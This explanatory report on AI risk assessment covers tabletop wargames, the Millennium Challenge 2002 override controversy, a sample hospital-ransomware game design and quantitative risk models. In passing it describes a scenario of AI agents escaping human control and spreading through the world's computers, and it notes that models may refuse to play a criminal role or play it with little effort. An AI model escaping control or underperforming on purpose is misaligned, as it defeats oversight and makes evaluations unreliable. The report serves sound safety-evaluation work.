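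RAND has run its game more often, with a simpler format. Its "Day After AGI" exercises (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly AI that matches people at all intellectual work) take two hours and usually have 10 to 16 players, who act as the US president's national security advisers in a crisis that RAND writes in advance. The team had run 52 exercises with nine scenarios by October 2025, according to Rich Girven of RAND.

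*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of one scenario, Robot Insurgency. In the first turn, a huge cyberattack hits the United States and nobody knows who is behind it. A week later in the scenario, the players learn that AI agents have escaped human control and are spreading through the world's computers. The players wanted very different responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists or an AI, so they gave high priority to finding the source quickly. They also wanted backup systems for critical infrastructure and a plan written before the crisis. The exercise can show what officials feel they lack, but because nobody plays the AI, it cannot show how such an AI would react to them.

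Two more reports in the series cover other scenarios. Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025), in *Infinite Potential*, ran the Two Moonshots scenario six times to study how the US government should prepare for advanced AI. Shenk, Chessen and colleagues (2026), in *Infinite Potential*, ran ten exercises about a virus designed with AI, with 119 participants. Proposals from these exercises included better biological early-warning systems and monitoring of how dangerous AI capabilities spread.

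The AI Futures Project, a small research group, ran about 25 tabletop exercises to help it write *AI 2027* (2025), a detailed scenario of how AI might develop. Participants played governments, AI companies and the AI systems themselves. Having someone play the AI makes the game livelier than RAND's, but that player has to guess what goals an AI would have.

*Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes three exercises for governments, one each in Germany, the Netherlands and France. The UK's AI Security Institute helped to run them, with RAND Europe and the Canadian research institute Mila as partners. In each country, 15 to 20 senior officials played cabinet ministers in a crisis involving AI, to practise handling such problems. Breaking Defense reported on an exercise that the US Army held with its Cyber Command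 and executives from 14 technology companies. It was set in 2027, and the enemy used AI to launch repeated cyberattacks that adapted to the Army's defences. One question for the players was whether people should supervise the defence less closely in wartime than in peacetime.

All of these games explored policy or trained people. None tested the risk from a particular model, and neither developers nor the EU's AI Office appear to have published a game that did. The AI Security Institute tests particular models on simulated networks, but with no opposing player. A developer could combine the two approaches by having people play the criminals and the defenders, and using the model's test results to decide what the model can do for them.

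### Language models as players

Language models could make it much easier to repeat a game. Cancian and colleagues thought in 2023 that teaching computers to play their game through millions of repetitions would take large teams of expert programmers, but a language model can start from written rules.

*Human vs. Machine* (2024), by Max Lamparth and colleagues, compared how 214 national security experts and language models from OpenAI responded to a fictional crisis between the United States and China. The models' choices broadly resembled the experts', but they could be more aggressive, and they differed significantly on individual actions. Telling a model that its players were pacifists or "aggressive sociopaths" made no significant difference. When the models acted out a team's discussion, the simulated players were unnaturally agreeable. A developer who asks a model to play a cautious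 criminal and then a reckless one might therefore get the same behaviour both times.

In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London had three newer models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. The models bluffed and reasoned about what their opponents believed, which a good Red player has to do. But at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in about 95 percent of the games, and no model gave in. GPT-5.2 was restrained in games without a time limit but escalated sharply in those with a deadline. All the players were models, so the experiment does not show how people would have behaved under the same rules. More capable models have since come out and may play differently.

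A thousand games between copies of one model are cheap to run, but they are more like one person playing a thousand times than a thousand people playing once. If the criminals succeed in 700 of them, that doesn't mean real criminals have a 70 percent chance of success. The games are more useful for preparing a game with human players, because they can expose loopholes in the rules, show which assumptions change the ending, and provide moves for people to try. The developer should use models from several companies, since its own model may refuse to play a criminal or play one with little effort.

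### A half-day game for the hospital scenario

This design (with invented details) asks how far the criminals get when somebody is watching the hospital's network. It needs 13 people:

| Team | People | What they can see |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Red (the criminals) | A former police investigator, someone who has negotiated with extortionists, a junior programmer | Their own accounts, money and progress |
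| The hospital | A network manager, a security contractor, a senior doctor | Alarms on the hospital's network |
| The AI company | An analyst who monitors accounts, an executive who can close them | Activity on customers' accounts |
| Control | A facilitator, a network security expert, an engineer who tested the model, two notetakers | Everything |

The teams sit in separate rooms. In each turn they have 15 minutes to write their orders. Control takes 10 minutes to decide what happens, and another 10 to tell each team what it would notice.

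| Clock | Time in the game | Events |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0:00–0:30 | | Control explains the rules and assumptions |
| 0:30–1:05 | Six weeks | Red looks for a software flaw and writes code to exploit it |
| 1:05–1:40 | One night | Red tries to enter the hospital's network |
| 1:40–1:55 | | Break |
| 1:55–2:30 | Three days | Red tries to take control of the network; the hospital and the AI company may contact each other |
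| 2:30–3:05 | Five days | Red locks the records and demands money, or changes its plan |
| 3:05–3:50 | | The teams reveal their plans and discuss what happened |

Control bases its rulings on the model's test results wherever it can. If the model found a usable flaw in 4 of 10 test runs, Red succeeds by rolling 1 to 4 on a ten-sided die. Real criminals would try again after a failure, so Red may buy more rolls. The median cost of GPT-6.2 Astra's runs on the Zero Energy network was $168, so Red's €50,000 would pay for nearly 300 attempts even at one dollar to the euro. If the attempts are independent, a 40 percent chance of success becomes 78 percent after three. Each extra roll therefore takes Red some time and gives the AI company another chance to notice the account.

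No test shows how often hospital staff notice an intruder. Two outside experts should each write down an estimate before the first game, and control can use the higher one in some games and the lower one in others. If Red does something the rules do not cover, control decides what happens and writes down why. Control must not push Red back towards the expected plan. Doing so made the US exercise Millennium Challenge 2002 notorious.

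**Records.** The notetakers keep every written order and fill in one line for each ruling before the next turn starts:

| Turn | Order and reason | Ruling | Basis |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | Red enters through the laboratory's computers, expecting nobody to watch them at night | Red gets in, but sets off one alarm | Experts' estimate; Red needed 5 or less and rolled 3 |
| 3 | The hospital disconnects the laboratory but doesn't tell the AI company | Red loses some of its access and keeps its accounts | Control's judgement |

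Before leaving, each player also privately writes down which ruling was the hardest to believe. If several people name the same ruling, control should change the rule behind it before the next game.

Four half-day games are a reasonable minimum, with new players each time because people who have already played know what is coming. The first two games should use the same assumptions. The third removes the night watch, and the fourth restores it but lets the AI company warn the hospital automatically when it closes a suspicious account. If the first two games end very differently, the players or the dice may affect the outcome as much as the night watch does, and the developer needs to run more games before it can compare the versions.

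## Keeping the adversary free to win: Millennium Challenge 2002

Paul Van Riper, a retired Marine general, commanded Red in Millennium Challenge 2002, the US exercise in which the controllers pushed Red back towards the expected plan. He described the exercise in a report dated 12 August 2002. The journalist Nate Jones, who then worked at the National Security Archive, requested the report in 2013. According to the Archive (2024), five agencies reviewed it before the Pentagon released part of it in 2024. US Joint Forces Command, which ran the exercise, wrote its own, much longer report.

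### A test that could hardly fail

The exercise cost $250 million and took two years to prepare. It involved more than 13,500 people in 25 places across the United States, according to the opening summary of U.S. Joint Forces Command's *Millennium Challenge 2002 Final Report*. Some moved real ships, aircraft and troops, while others fought in a simulation that linked 42 computer models. The exercise ran from 24 July to 15 August and was set in 2007, during a war against a rogue general who controlled much of a country on the Persian Gulf.

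The command wanted to assess "rapid decisive operations", a concept for winning wars in weeks rather than months. Two of the ideas behind it depended on predicting the enemy's behaviour. "Operational net assessment" combined intelligence on the enemy's forces, economy and politics to work out how it would react. "Effects-based operations" meant choosing actions, from air strikes to financial pressure, for their effect on the enemy's behaviour. A fair test of either idea needs an enemy who can do something unexpected.

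The planning documents left it unclear what would count as failure. Van Riper (2002), in *Opposition Force Senior Mentor's Observations of Millennium Challenge 2002*, quotes the command's analysis plan, which defined success as "validation, refinement, modification, and/or revision" of the concept. Almost any outcome short of abandoning the concept would meet that definition. According to another document, the purpose was to "demonstrate and assess" the concept. Organisers of a demonstration fix whatever goes wrong and carry on, but in an assessment the failure may itself be the result they need.

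### How Red lost its freedom

Before the game began, Red's staff had to justify in detail every capability they asked for, while Blue received weapons that were still in development. The navy expected its first 50 interceptors of one type in 2008, a year after the imagined war, but Blue fired 117 of them. Van Riper concluded that nobody should learn anything from the success of Blue's missile defence.

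Blue's forces also reached the Gulf unopposed. The exercise skipped the 17 days before the start, and control refused to let Red lay mines or fire missiles from merchant ships during that time. Once play began, Red could not start any significant attack between 9 p.m. and 9 a.m. The organisers said they had too few people to run the game around the clock. They changed this rule twice, and under the final version Blue's ground forces could start a fight at night but Red's could not.

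Red still won the first battle. Blue had sent an ultimatum, and Van Riper decided his character had to strike first. He sent sensitive orders by courier and used lights to signal to his pilots, so Blue had few radio messages to intercept. Jones's *How the U.S. military lost a $250 million war game in minutes* reports that Red destroyed 19 ships in ten minutes, including an aircraft carrier.

Control ruled that Blue had lost only four ships, none of them a major warship or an amphibious ship. Van Riper writes that control based the number on the "minimal ships needed to enable Blue JTF to continue the exercise" (the JTF is the joint task force, Blue's whole force).

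His report describes a flaw in the simulation that weakens his own case, at least slightly. The staff later found that the simulation had stopped Blue's defences from shooting down missiles launched from aircraft. A retired naval officer with 30 years' experience, who had made the first count of the losses, recounted them without the hits from those missiles. This reduced the losses by one ship, the cruiser *Antietam*.

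On 29 July the exercise director began giving orders directly to Red's forces, bypassing Van Riper. The stated reason was that Blue had not created the conditions for its landings, which had to match the movements of real troops. Control sent messages telling operators to switch on Red's air-defence radars and "absorb" Blue's strikes. If that did not clear a path for Blue's aircraft, control would turn the defences off.

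*Expeditionary Test*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, reported only the outcome. It quoted the general in charge of Blue's air forces as saying that stealth aircraft had "kick[ed] down the door" of the enemy's air defences. Some of that success may have been real, because Blue had already destroyed several systems by 29 July, but readers of the article could not tell how much.

Van Riper stepped down as Red's commander and stayed on as an adviser. His report describes many more interventions, including these:

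| Date | What control did | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 27 July | Stopped terrorists from shooting down an airliner that was carrying Blue's forces | The computer that handled the deployment had too little memory to change the schedule |
| 29 July | Refused Red's plan to use nerve gas if Blue invaded the mainland | It did not fit the Red general's character |
| 1 August | Refused a second request to use chemical weapons | Blue's response would have involved information too secret for the exercise |
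| 5 August | Had Red's troops surrender on two of four disputed islands | Blue could not gather enough force to attack all four |
| 5 to 9 August | Scripted the Red general's location each day until Blue killed him as planned | Blue's sensors could not find him in the simulation |

Scripting also produced evidence for the concept. Blue planned a special forces raid using information taken straight from control's staff. At a review on 1 August, Blue's commander presented the plan as a sign that operational net assessment worked. According to Van Riper, staff later worked backwards to connect the raid to the assessment's database.

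### The command's defence

General William Kernan, who headed Joint Forces Command, answered the criticism at a September 2002 press briefing, transcribed in the U.S. Department of Defense's *Gen. Kernan And Maj. Gen. Cash Discuss Millennium Challenge's Lessons Learned* (2002). He argued mainly that time was short. He had certain transport aircraft for only 36 hours and about 17 days for the whole exercise, because the armed forces needed the equipment for real operations. If Red had contaminated a landing area in a real war, Blue would have waited or landed somewhere else. Blue could do neither with live troops on American training grounds, so control told Red that it could not use the weapons. This was the third explanation for the ban. All three may be true, but nobody can now tell which one led to it.

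Kernan also had a good argument about the fleet. The real ships had to stay in approved training lanes, and the simulation copied their positions, which put the virtual fleet within sight of Red's coast when the navy would normally have stayed over the horizon. The staff had also turned off some of the ships' self-defence systems in the model because those systems kept attacking civilian traffic. The naval officer's recount covered only missiles launched from aircraft, so it does not show how many ships a fleet in a normal position would have lost.

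But the attack did test operational net assessment, because the assessment should have warned Blue. General Dean Cash, who directed the experiment, told the same briefing that he had known the attack was coming and had watched Blue's staff miss it, although their commander sensed something. Van Riper mentions two clues in his report. About two-thirds of the aircraft planned for the attack had rehearsed it on 26 July, and Blue's own intelligence had noticed training for simultaneous strikes on an important American ship. Errors in the ship models can't explain why the staff overlooked these clues.

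Kernan insisted that nobody had decided the result in advance. That is hard to reconcile with the final report, in which the command admitted constraining Red "to the point where the end state was scripted" and thereby ensuring a Blue victory. Fixed schedules explain the landings fairly well, but not why Blue had interceptors that hadn't been built yet.

Van Riper's account has gaps too, because he saw the game only from Red's side. He complained that Blue had hardly tried to influence Red through broadcasts and leaflets. Control's staff told him afterwards that Blue had tried many times, but for some reason nobody had passed the material to Red.

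### Restarting a game and validating a concept

Refloating the ships was acceptable. Van Riper had played in many wargames and expected a reset, according to an article in the newsletter *Inside the Pentagon* excerpted by OODA Loop. He objected to the orders that followed, such as a ban on shooting down the Marines' new V-22 transport aircraft. The red-team researcher Micah Zenko defended the reset in an interview with Jones, arguing that the live exercises could not have continued realistically without a fleet.

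A restarted game can still produce evidence, but on narrower questions. In Millennium Challenge, a commander flew across the country while staying in touch with more than 400 planners and commanders, and lost contact for only about 15 minutes. Kernan wanted to buy that communications system at once. The scripting mostly doesn't undermine this finding, because Red's choices had little to do with whether the equipment worked. But the game doesn't support a claim that the new concept defeats a clever enemy, because Blue no longer faced one from 29 July.

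The command partly respected this difference. Kernan said that it had put forward only two of its four main concepts, and that effects-based operations and operational net assessment were not ready. The two it put forward, a standing headquarters and a group for coordinating with civilian agencies, depend less on what the enemy does. But Anderson and Dilegge, who both worked with a red team that supported the exercise, write that the command's deputy commander called the concepts "validated", and that this drove Van Riper to go public. The trade magazine SIGNAL also reported that the exercise had "tested and validated" new concepts.

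The official account barely mentioned the first battle. Control had promised Red that the analysis would note the results of the earlier runs, but Anderson and Dilegge write that it did not. The final report mentioned the loss of the carrier group, which the command rated "moderately unsuccessful", but the public could not read the report for about ten years. Meanwhile, Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld had asked Kernan which lessons from the exercise the Pentagon should apply to Iraq.

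### The Japanese games before Midway

The U.S. Naval Institute's *War Game Raises Questions* (2002) compared the refloated fleet with the Japanese navy's games before Midway, in which umpires supposedly cancelled the sinking of several carriers to avoid offending their superiors. *H-006-1*, from the US Navy's Naval History and Heritage Command, repeats a version of the story.

Naval War College Museum's *You Sank My Aircraft Carrier!* (2021) describes a Japanese wargame held aboard the battleship *Yamato*, then questions the details. In its account, the player commanding the American forces sent bombers from Midway against the Japanese carriers. An umpire rolled dice and got nine hits, enough to sink the *Akagi* and the *Kaga*. Rear Admiral Ugaki Matome, who was running the game, cut the hits to three, which kept the *Akagi* afloat. The *Kaga* stayed sunk, but reappeared in a later game about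 a different operation.

This whole account comes from one witness, Fuchida Mitsuo, an air commander who described the game in a 1951 book. No records of the game survive, and historians have found several errors in Fuchida's other accounts, including a false claim that he attended the Japanese surrender. Even if he was right about the dice, Ugaki had a sensible reason to overrule them, because bombers flying at high altitude rarely hit moving ships. In the real battle, the high-altitude bombers from Midway hit no Japanese ships, and dive bombers from the American carriers did the damage.

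The *Kaga*'s return looks like an ordinary reset for a new game. Cutting nine hits to three was an override, probably a correct one, but it could still have deprived the Japanese of a useful warning. If the umpires had written down the nine hits and their reason for rejecting them, someone might have asked what would happen if a more accurate kind of aircraft attacked. Without a record, historians can't be sure the override took place.

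### What a developer should write down

Millennium Challenge had paratroopers waiting for the game to continue. An AI company may instead have a release date, and its staff will be tempted to change a result that threatens that date. Four written records would make such a change harder to hide.

The first is a dated statement of what would count as failure, which the developer should file before anyone plays. For the hospital game, it might read: "If the criminals lock the records in either of the first two games, we will not claim that a night watch makes this attack unlikely to succeed." The developer should also state that if control starts giving Red its orders, the rest of the game counts only as training.

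The second is a log of every override. The control group's ordinary rulings belong in the notetakers' record. The override log is only for cases in which control sets aside a result or forbids a move that Red could realistically make. Two invented entries show what it should contain:

| Turn | What happened | What control decided | Who decided, and why | What the game can no longer show |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
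| 1 | The AI company notices the attack and closes all ten of Red's accounts | Red keeps one account | The facilitator; otherwise the hospital team would have nothing to do | How likely the criminals are to get past the account monitoring |
| 3 | Red phones the hospital, pretends to be technical support and asks for a password | Red may not make the call | The network expert; nobody has estimated how often this works | How far the criminals could get by deceiving staff |

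The last column matters most because it limits what the developer may claim later. In the first entry, control's decision helps Red, and such decisions belong in the log as much as those that help the defenders. If every override helps the same side, a reviewer should ask why. The team that built the account monitoring should neither run the game nor analyse its results, because Anderson and Dilegge would not let the people who own a concept do either.

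The third record is the result, both raw and revised. Millennium Challenge produced three results for the fleet: the naval officer's first count, his corrected count with one ship fewer, and control's count of four. The first contained a known error and the third was meant to keep the exercise going, so a reader needs all three to judge any of them. For the hospital game, the developer might report in its Model Report that the account monitoring stopped the criminals in the first turn, and that they locked the records after control gave them back one account. Reporting only the second outcome would make the model look more dangerous than the game had shown, while reporting only the first would leave out what happens when the monitoring fails.

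The last is a separate report by the red cell, which control may answer but not edit. Van Riper's report is a good model because, for almost every restriction, he briefly judged how much it would affect the assessment, from minimal to very significant. He rated the confusion over the changing night rules as minimal and the loss of a "thinking and adaptive" enemy as very significant. He also listed what he could not see from his side. A red cell could do the same for a half-day game in two or three pages, and should finish before it sees the developer's conclusions.

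Kernan suggested setting Van Riper's points beside the command's replies, which is a good format for control's answer. The developer should attach both documents to its Model Report so the AI Office doesn't have to rely on one side's summary. It should also decide in advance who else may read them. Kernan said Van Riper had classified his report as secret. Both men thought much of it could be made public, but that took 22 years. A red cell that has worked out how to attack hospitals will also have details that need protecting, so it should write a second version without them in the same week.

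## What a game can show and how scenarios become risk estimates

If the criminals in the hospital game lock the records, the developer still doesn't know whether real criminals would succeed, even if the control group left Red alone and nobody changed a result. Pentagon officials told GAO that wargames are not predictive and that nobody should use a single game to justify a major decision. But according to military planning guidance quoted by GAO, the combined results of several wargames and experiments can provide an "evidentiary basis for investment decisions".

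### Why one game proves little

*The Epistemology of War Gaming* (Rubel 2006) gives the most careful account of what people can learn from a game. Rubel, who then chaired the wargaming department of the US Naval War College, argues that people play out wars because wars contain too many unknowns to calculate, and that the results of a game are uncertain for the same reason. At best, a game indicates what might happen and which decisions might lead to which effects. Whether those decisions would have the same effects in a real war also depends on everything the designers left out.

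Most games run only once, so luck can decide them. In a game at the college, a small Red force crushed a larger Blue fleet after about five lucky dice rolls in a row, each with a one in five chance. The chance of five such rolls is roughly 3 in 10,000. A Blue player complained, "This is a dice game, not a capabilities game!" As with the Taiwan games, only repeating the game could have shown that the result was a fluke.

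Another problem, Rubel finds, is that players take more risks than real commanders because no lives are at stake, no subordinates object, and nothing happens after the last turn. In Cold War games, Blue players often left their amphibious ships in exposed positions and lost them. Similarly, a former police investigator who plays a criminal in the hospital game doesn't risk prison, so may attack more boldly than a real gang would.

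A game designer's assumptions can matter more than anything the players do. In June 2001, former governors and other senior figures played Dark Winter, a game about a smallpox attack on the United States. The designers assumed that each patient would infect ten others, which made the epidemic practically unstoppable. Perla and McGrady (2011) consider this number far too high in *Why Wargaming Works*. Other designers later reused some of the game's assumptions for different diseases.

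A game's directors can also build an assumption into it without writing it down. In a 2000 Naval War College game, Blue's commanders had to act very fast to avoid terrible losses. The directors pressed the few experts playing the national leadership to decide quickly. They did, and Blue struck first and won easily. The organisers concluded that fast, networked command was very valuable. Rubel rejects this conclusion because real political leaders would hardly have approved the attack so smoothly.

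Players may believe such results anyway. Rubel calls the worst products of wargaming "valid-looking garbage". Perla and McGrady, who both worked at the Center for Naval Analyses, a research centre for the US Navy, think games change people because the players live through a story and feel responsible for how it ends. They point out that games have this effect just as well when the facts are wrong. Former senator Sam Nunn, who had played the president in Dark Winter, told Congress of "simulated shock, stress, and horror" and said he had "determined from our wargame" that public health was now a national security issue. He may well have been right, but the game was poor evidence for this because its infection rate was doubtful.

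Some findings don't depend on the game's dice, players or assumptions. In one homeland security game, a state's emergency agency learned that it had to formally request federal help, which it had expected to arrive automatically. That requirement also applied outside the game. If the AI company's analyst discovers during the hospital game that nobody at her company knows whom to call at a hospital at night, the company can act on that the next morning.

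### The cycle of research

Officials and contractors all told GAO that a wargame belongs in a "cycle of research". Players come across a question nobody had thought to ask. Analysts then study it with data or a computer simulation, and troops test the answer in an exercise with real equipment. The designers use what they have learned in the next game.

In 2022 the US Army was partway through a series of three games about how it might fight after 2035, and used them to decide which topics to simulate on a computer. The Marine Corps says it combined games with exercises, experiments and other analysis before deciding to cut or shrink some types of unit, and that it still tests its new concepts in the same ways.

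Playing many games is not enough to complete the cycle. Rubel describes a large military organisation that pooled the findings of many games and gave more weight to those that came up most often. But the findings were mostly comments from senior experts, and organisers tended to invite the same experts to game after game, so an expert who repeated a favourite opinion five times could have it counted as five findings.

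For the hospital scenario, one turn of the cycle might start with a game whose outcome depends on whether anyone notices the intruders at night. More games can't establish how often that happens, but the developer could ask a few hospitals to let hired testers break in without warning the night staff. The next game could then use the share of break-ins that were noticed as the odds of detection.

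### The US Navy's games between the world wars

People usually cite the Naval War College's games of the 1920s and 1930s as proof that wargaming works. Students there repeatedly played out a war against Japan. Admiral Chester Nimitz, who commanded the US Pacific Fleet when the real war came, said afterwards that people had fought it in so many ways in the college's game rooms that nothing surprised him except the kamikaze attacks.

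Nimitz's testimony is impressive, but he was on the winning side and was recalling games played decades earlier. If students play a war in enough different ways, one of the games will resemble almost anything that happens later. To know whether the games were good guides, a historian would also have to count the games in which something seemed important but never happened in the war. Nimitz mentions only one kind of miss, an event that no game had contained. The Japanese navy also gamed its plans for Midway, a battle it lost, and that example is not usually cited as proof that wargaming works.

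Perla and McGrady call the record since then "uneven". They compare the interwar games with one that the US disaster agency FEMA played in July 2004, which did not seem to help the agency respond to Hurricane Katrina the following year. Nobody can calculate a success rate from such examples, because people remember the famous games and the Pentagon has not recorded the results of all the others.

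The interwar games are better evidence for two narrower claims. Perla and McGrady credit them with training the commanders who later won the war, which the games could do without predicting any battle. The navy also tested ideas from the games with real ships, so the college was already part of something like the cycle of research. An AI developer can reasonably hope for both benefits, but citing Nimitz doesn't justify trusting the outcome of its own four games.

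### Six steps from a scenario to a number

The Code also requires a developer to turn its scenarios into risk estimates, using methods that are at least state of the art. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which drew on a workshop with 22 experts, reports that there is no agreement on what the state of the art is.

The most complete published proposal comes from Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*. They work at SaferAI, a research organisation, and wrote the method with the Code in mind. It has six steps:

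1. Choose the scenarios by combining types of attacker, target and attack. For cyberattacks this gave 560 combinations. The team kept the plausible ones, and favoured those that had been common in the past or in which AI was likely to make a difference.
2. Break each scenario into numbers that somebody can estimate: how many attackers there are, how many attempts each makes in a year, the chance of success at each stage of the attack, and the damage from a successful one.
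3. Estimate these numbers for a world in which AI gives attackers no real help, using crime statistics, incident reports and expert advice.
4. Pick an indicator of AI ability for each number. So far this has been a benchmark, a standard set of test tasks.
5. Ask experts how each number would change if attackers had an AI model that could solve the benchmark's tasks up to a certain difficulty. The experts give a lowest, a highest and a best guess, and say how confident they are in the range. They discuss the answers as a group and then revise them alone.
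6. Combine the answers by computer. The program draws one value for each number from one expert's ranges and calculates the annual damage. It repeats this many times across all the experts, which produces a range of possible results instead of a single figure.

Steps 4 and 5 are attractive because experts do the slow work only once. When a new model comes out, the developer can look up its benchmark score and read off the new estimate. But the experts' work on a single scenario can take up to a month part-time.

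To check whether its reviewers were paying attention, the team also secretly falsified three of the 12 probabilities it sent to one cybersecurity expert. He objected to all three. The result is encouraging, and other teams could easily copy the test, but it involved only one person.

### What the cyber estimates are worth

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to nine scenarios, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states. In the one closest to the hospital scenario, a criminal group extorts small organisations by locking and stealing their data. Each expert had to give 50 estimates per round for that scenario alone. The team approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part.

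Human experts estimated the effect of AI only for the extortion scenario. For the other eight, the team had Claude Sonnet 4.5, a language model, play five invented experts, and one human checked its numbers. The team could compare the simulated experts with the human ones on the extortion scenario. The simulated experts' estimates of the chances of success at each stage were within 6 percent of the humans' on average, but their estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers were as much as 70 percent lower. After the program combined the estimates, the humans' figure for how much AI raises the total risk could be more than ten times the simulated experts' figure.

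The humans were not obviously right. One, apparently without noticing, gave an estimate for attacks with AI that was a third of the figure for attacks without it. Another gave the same estimate for every level of AI ability.

In seven of the nine scenarios, the best AI models of the time increased the expected damage. In the other two, espionage and extortion of large companies, they appeared to reduce it. The simulated experts argued that AI tools would sometimes hinder an attacker, which is possible. But part of the reduction came from their giving narrower ranges than the original estimates, which lowered the average. The largest increase was for phishing, although neither of the two benchmarks tests whether a model can deceive people.

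The team advises against using the exact numbers for decisions. The numbers are also dated, because they are for the best models of October 2025. The team's second set of estimates, for a future model that could reliably solve every task in both benchmarks, was significantly higher. Two models took over the hardened Zero Energy network in December 2026, so the second set is probably the better guide to today's risk.

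Publishing doubtful numbers can still be useful. A critic who thinks AI will double the number of attackers can look up the team's figure and dispute it, which nobody can do with a word like "significant". Later events can also publicly prove some of the estimates wrong. In their paper on the method, Murray and colleagues report that one of their risk models predicts many more attacks per criminal group that both lock and steal data, once AI models can solve all of BountyBench, one of the two benchmarks. They expect the increase to be large enough for security companies to see. If it doesn't come, the team will have to revise the risk model, although the cause may be hard to isolate because defences and AI models will both have changed in the meantime.

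A catastrophe offers no such check. Jackson and colleagues put the problem plainly: nobody can validate an estimate of an event that has never happened, and the purpose of the estimate is to stop it from happening. They suggest testing parts of a risk model instead, for example by comparing one of its numbers with a trial in which novices attempt a task with and without AI. (Malcolm Murray is an author of all three papers, so some of this criticism is of his own work.)

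### Imagining first and pricing afterwards

Murray and colleagues admit that their way of choosing scenarios favours attacks that have happened before. They defended this on the grounds that wholly new kinds of attack would be a small part of the risk in the 12 months after they wrote, a period that has now ended.

*Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) starts from the attacks that nobody has thought of. It divides possible catastrophes into those that have happened, those that somebody has imagined, and those that nobody has imagined yet. One team writes detailed stories about events that have never happened, which moves those events from the third group to the second. A team of insurance underwriters, whose job is to price risks, then estimates how likely each event is and what it would cost. The two teams repeat this indefinitely.

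The teams should be independent of each other. Carpenter and colleagues reach this conclusion through a mathematical model, but there is also a practical reason, since someone who has spent a month working on a story about poisoned reservoirs is likely to find it convincing. The researchers expect the underwriters to correct excessive fear as well as complacency, because underwriters will give a frightening story a low probability if it requires many unlikely things to happen.

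Their precedent is terrorism insurance. In 2024 the US government's terrorism insurance programme asked insurers to estimate their losses from an imaginary car bomb that spreads radioactive material from a particular street corner in Atlanta, at 11 a.m. on a Tuesday, in a light wind from the south-west. With that much detail, an insurer can look up which of its customers are inside the contaminated area.

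The precedent is narrower than the proposal, however, because the insurers had to estimate what the bomb would cost if it exploded, and the question quoted in the paper does not cover how likely that was. Underwriters normally estimate likelihoods from past claims, but an unprecedented AI catastrophe has none, so they would have to use judgement, as Murray's experts do. The two proposals still fit together fairly well. A developer could use imaginative writers to widen the choice of scenarios in step 1, and underwriters to estimate the damage in step 2.

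### A worked sum and sensitivity analysis

The basic arithmetic is simple. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that criminals use the model in 20 attempts a year to extort hospitals. In each attempt they have to enter a network, take control of it, and lock the records before anybody stops them. The chances of success at each step are 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1, assuming the previous step worked. Their product is 0.01, or one success in a hundred attempts. Twenty attempts therefore lead to an expected 0.2 successes a year, and at €50 million per success, the expected harm is €10 million a year.

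The developer also has a description of a stronger attacker, as capable as the evidence allows:

| Step | Weaker attacker | Stronger attacker | Increase | Annual harm if only this step changes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Enter the network | 0.5 | 0.8 | 1.6 times | €16 million |
| Take control | 0.2 | 0.5 | 2.5 times | €25 million |
| Lock the records | 0.1 | 0.4 | 4 times | €40 million |
| All three | 0.01 | 0.16 | 16 times | €160 million |

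The stronger attacker succeeds 3.2 times a year and causes €160 million of harm. An expert might defend either column, yet the three changes together make the risk sixteen times as large. A developer who reported only "€10 million" would be hiding how much the estimate depends on its assumptions, which is the most important thing about it.

Sensitivity analysis means changing an assumption to see how much the conclusion changes. The conclusion that matters here is the decision about the model. If the developer had decided beforehand to accept no more than €500 million a year, both versions of the attacker would lead to the same decision, but with a limit of €50 million they would lead to different ones.

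The last column of the table shows where more research would help most. Locking the records, the third step, makes the largest difference because the developer knows least about its chance, which ranges from 0.1 to 0.4. Its place at the end of the attack doesn't matter, since doubling any of the three chances doubles the total. The third step accounts for half of the sixteenfold increase in the sense that it multiplies the total by four, and the other two steps together multiply it by four again. Murray and colleagues use the same kind of calculation to divide up the effect of AI in their nine cyber scenarios, and found that no single factor was the main cause across all of them.

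The developer can also work backwards from a limit on harm to get a much clearer target than "improve monitoring". To keep the harm from the stronger attacker below €50 million, a safeguard at the third step, such as a faster warning to the hospital, would have to cut the attacker's chance of success at that step from 0.4 to at most 0.125.

There are several ways to misread such a sum:

- An average of €10 million a year does not describe a normal year. If the attempts are independent, there is about an 82 percent chance that no attack succeeds in a given year. Otherwise the harm is €50 million or more.
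- The steps may rise and fall together. A model that is good at entering networks is probably good at taking control of them too. Suppose the weaker and the stronger attacker are equally likely to be the real one. The average of €10 million and €160 million is €85 million. If an analyst instead averages each step separately and then multiplies, the answer is €57 million, which is a third too low. Murray and colleagues avoid part of this error by taking all the numbers in each calculation from the same expert.
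- The sum covers one scenario. As Jackson and colleagues warn, adding up the scenarios that somebody has written gives a lower bound on the total risk. A lower bound can help a developer choose between two safeguards, but if it falls below the acceptable limit, that does not show the model to be safe.
- The harm is in euros. Emergency patients whom the hospital turns away do not appear in the total unless somebody puts a price on what happens to them.

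Adding steps to the calculation would make it look more scientific, but not necessarily make it better. Five numbers form ten pairs and ten numbers form 45, and nobody has good data on how the numbers in most of those pairs are related. Some of the workshop's participants doubted that the available data justified more complicated risk models. They thought it more realistic to aim for the right order of magnitude, ideally by building several simple models and comparing the results. If the same safeguard comes out best in every model, the developer can be fairly confident in choosing it, even if the estimates in euros differ.

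The US armed services seldom varied their assumptions, even though they had simulations of whole campaigns. Varying the assumptions in a calculation like this one takes only a spreadsheet and an afternoon.

### What a game can add to the sum

A game is good at showing that the calculation has the wrong steps. The developer had assumed that the criminals could get in only by exploiting a software flaw, with a 0.5 chance of success. Suppose control now lets Red phone the hospital and ask for a password. If the call has an independent 0.3 chance of working and the criminals can try both methods, they fail only when both methods fail. Their chance of getting in becomes 1 − (0.5 × 0.7) = 0.65, and the weaker attacker's expected harm rises from €10 million to €13 million.

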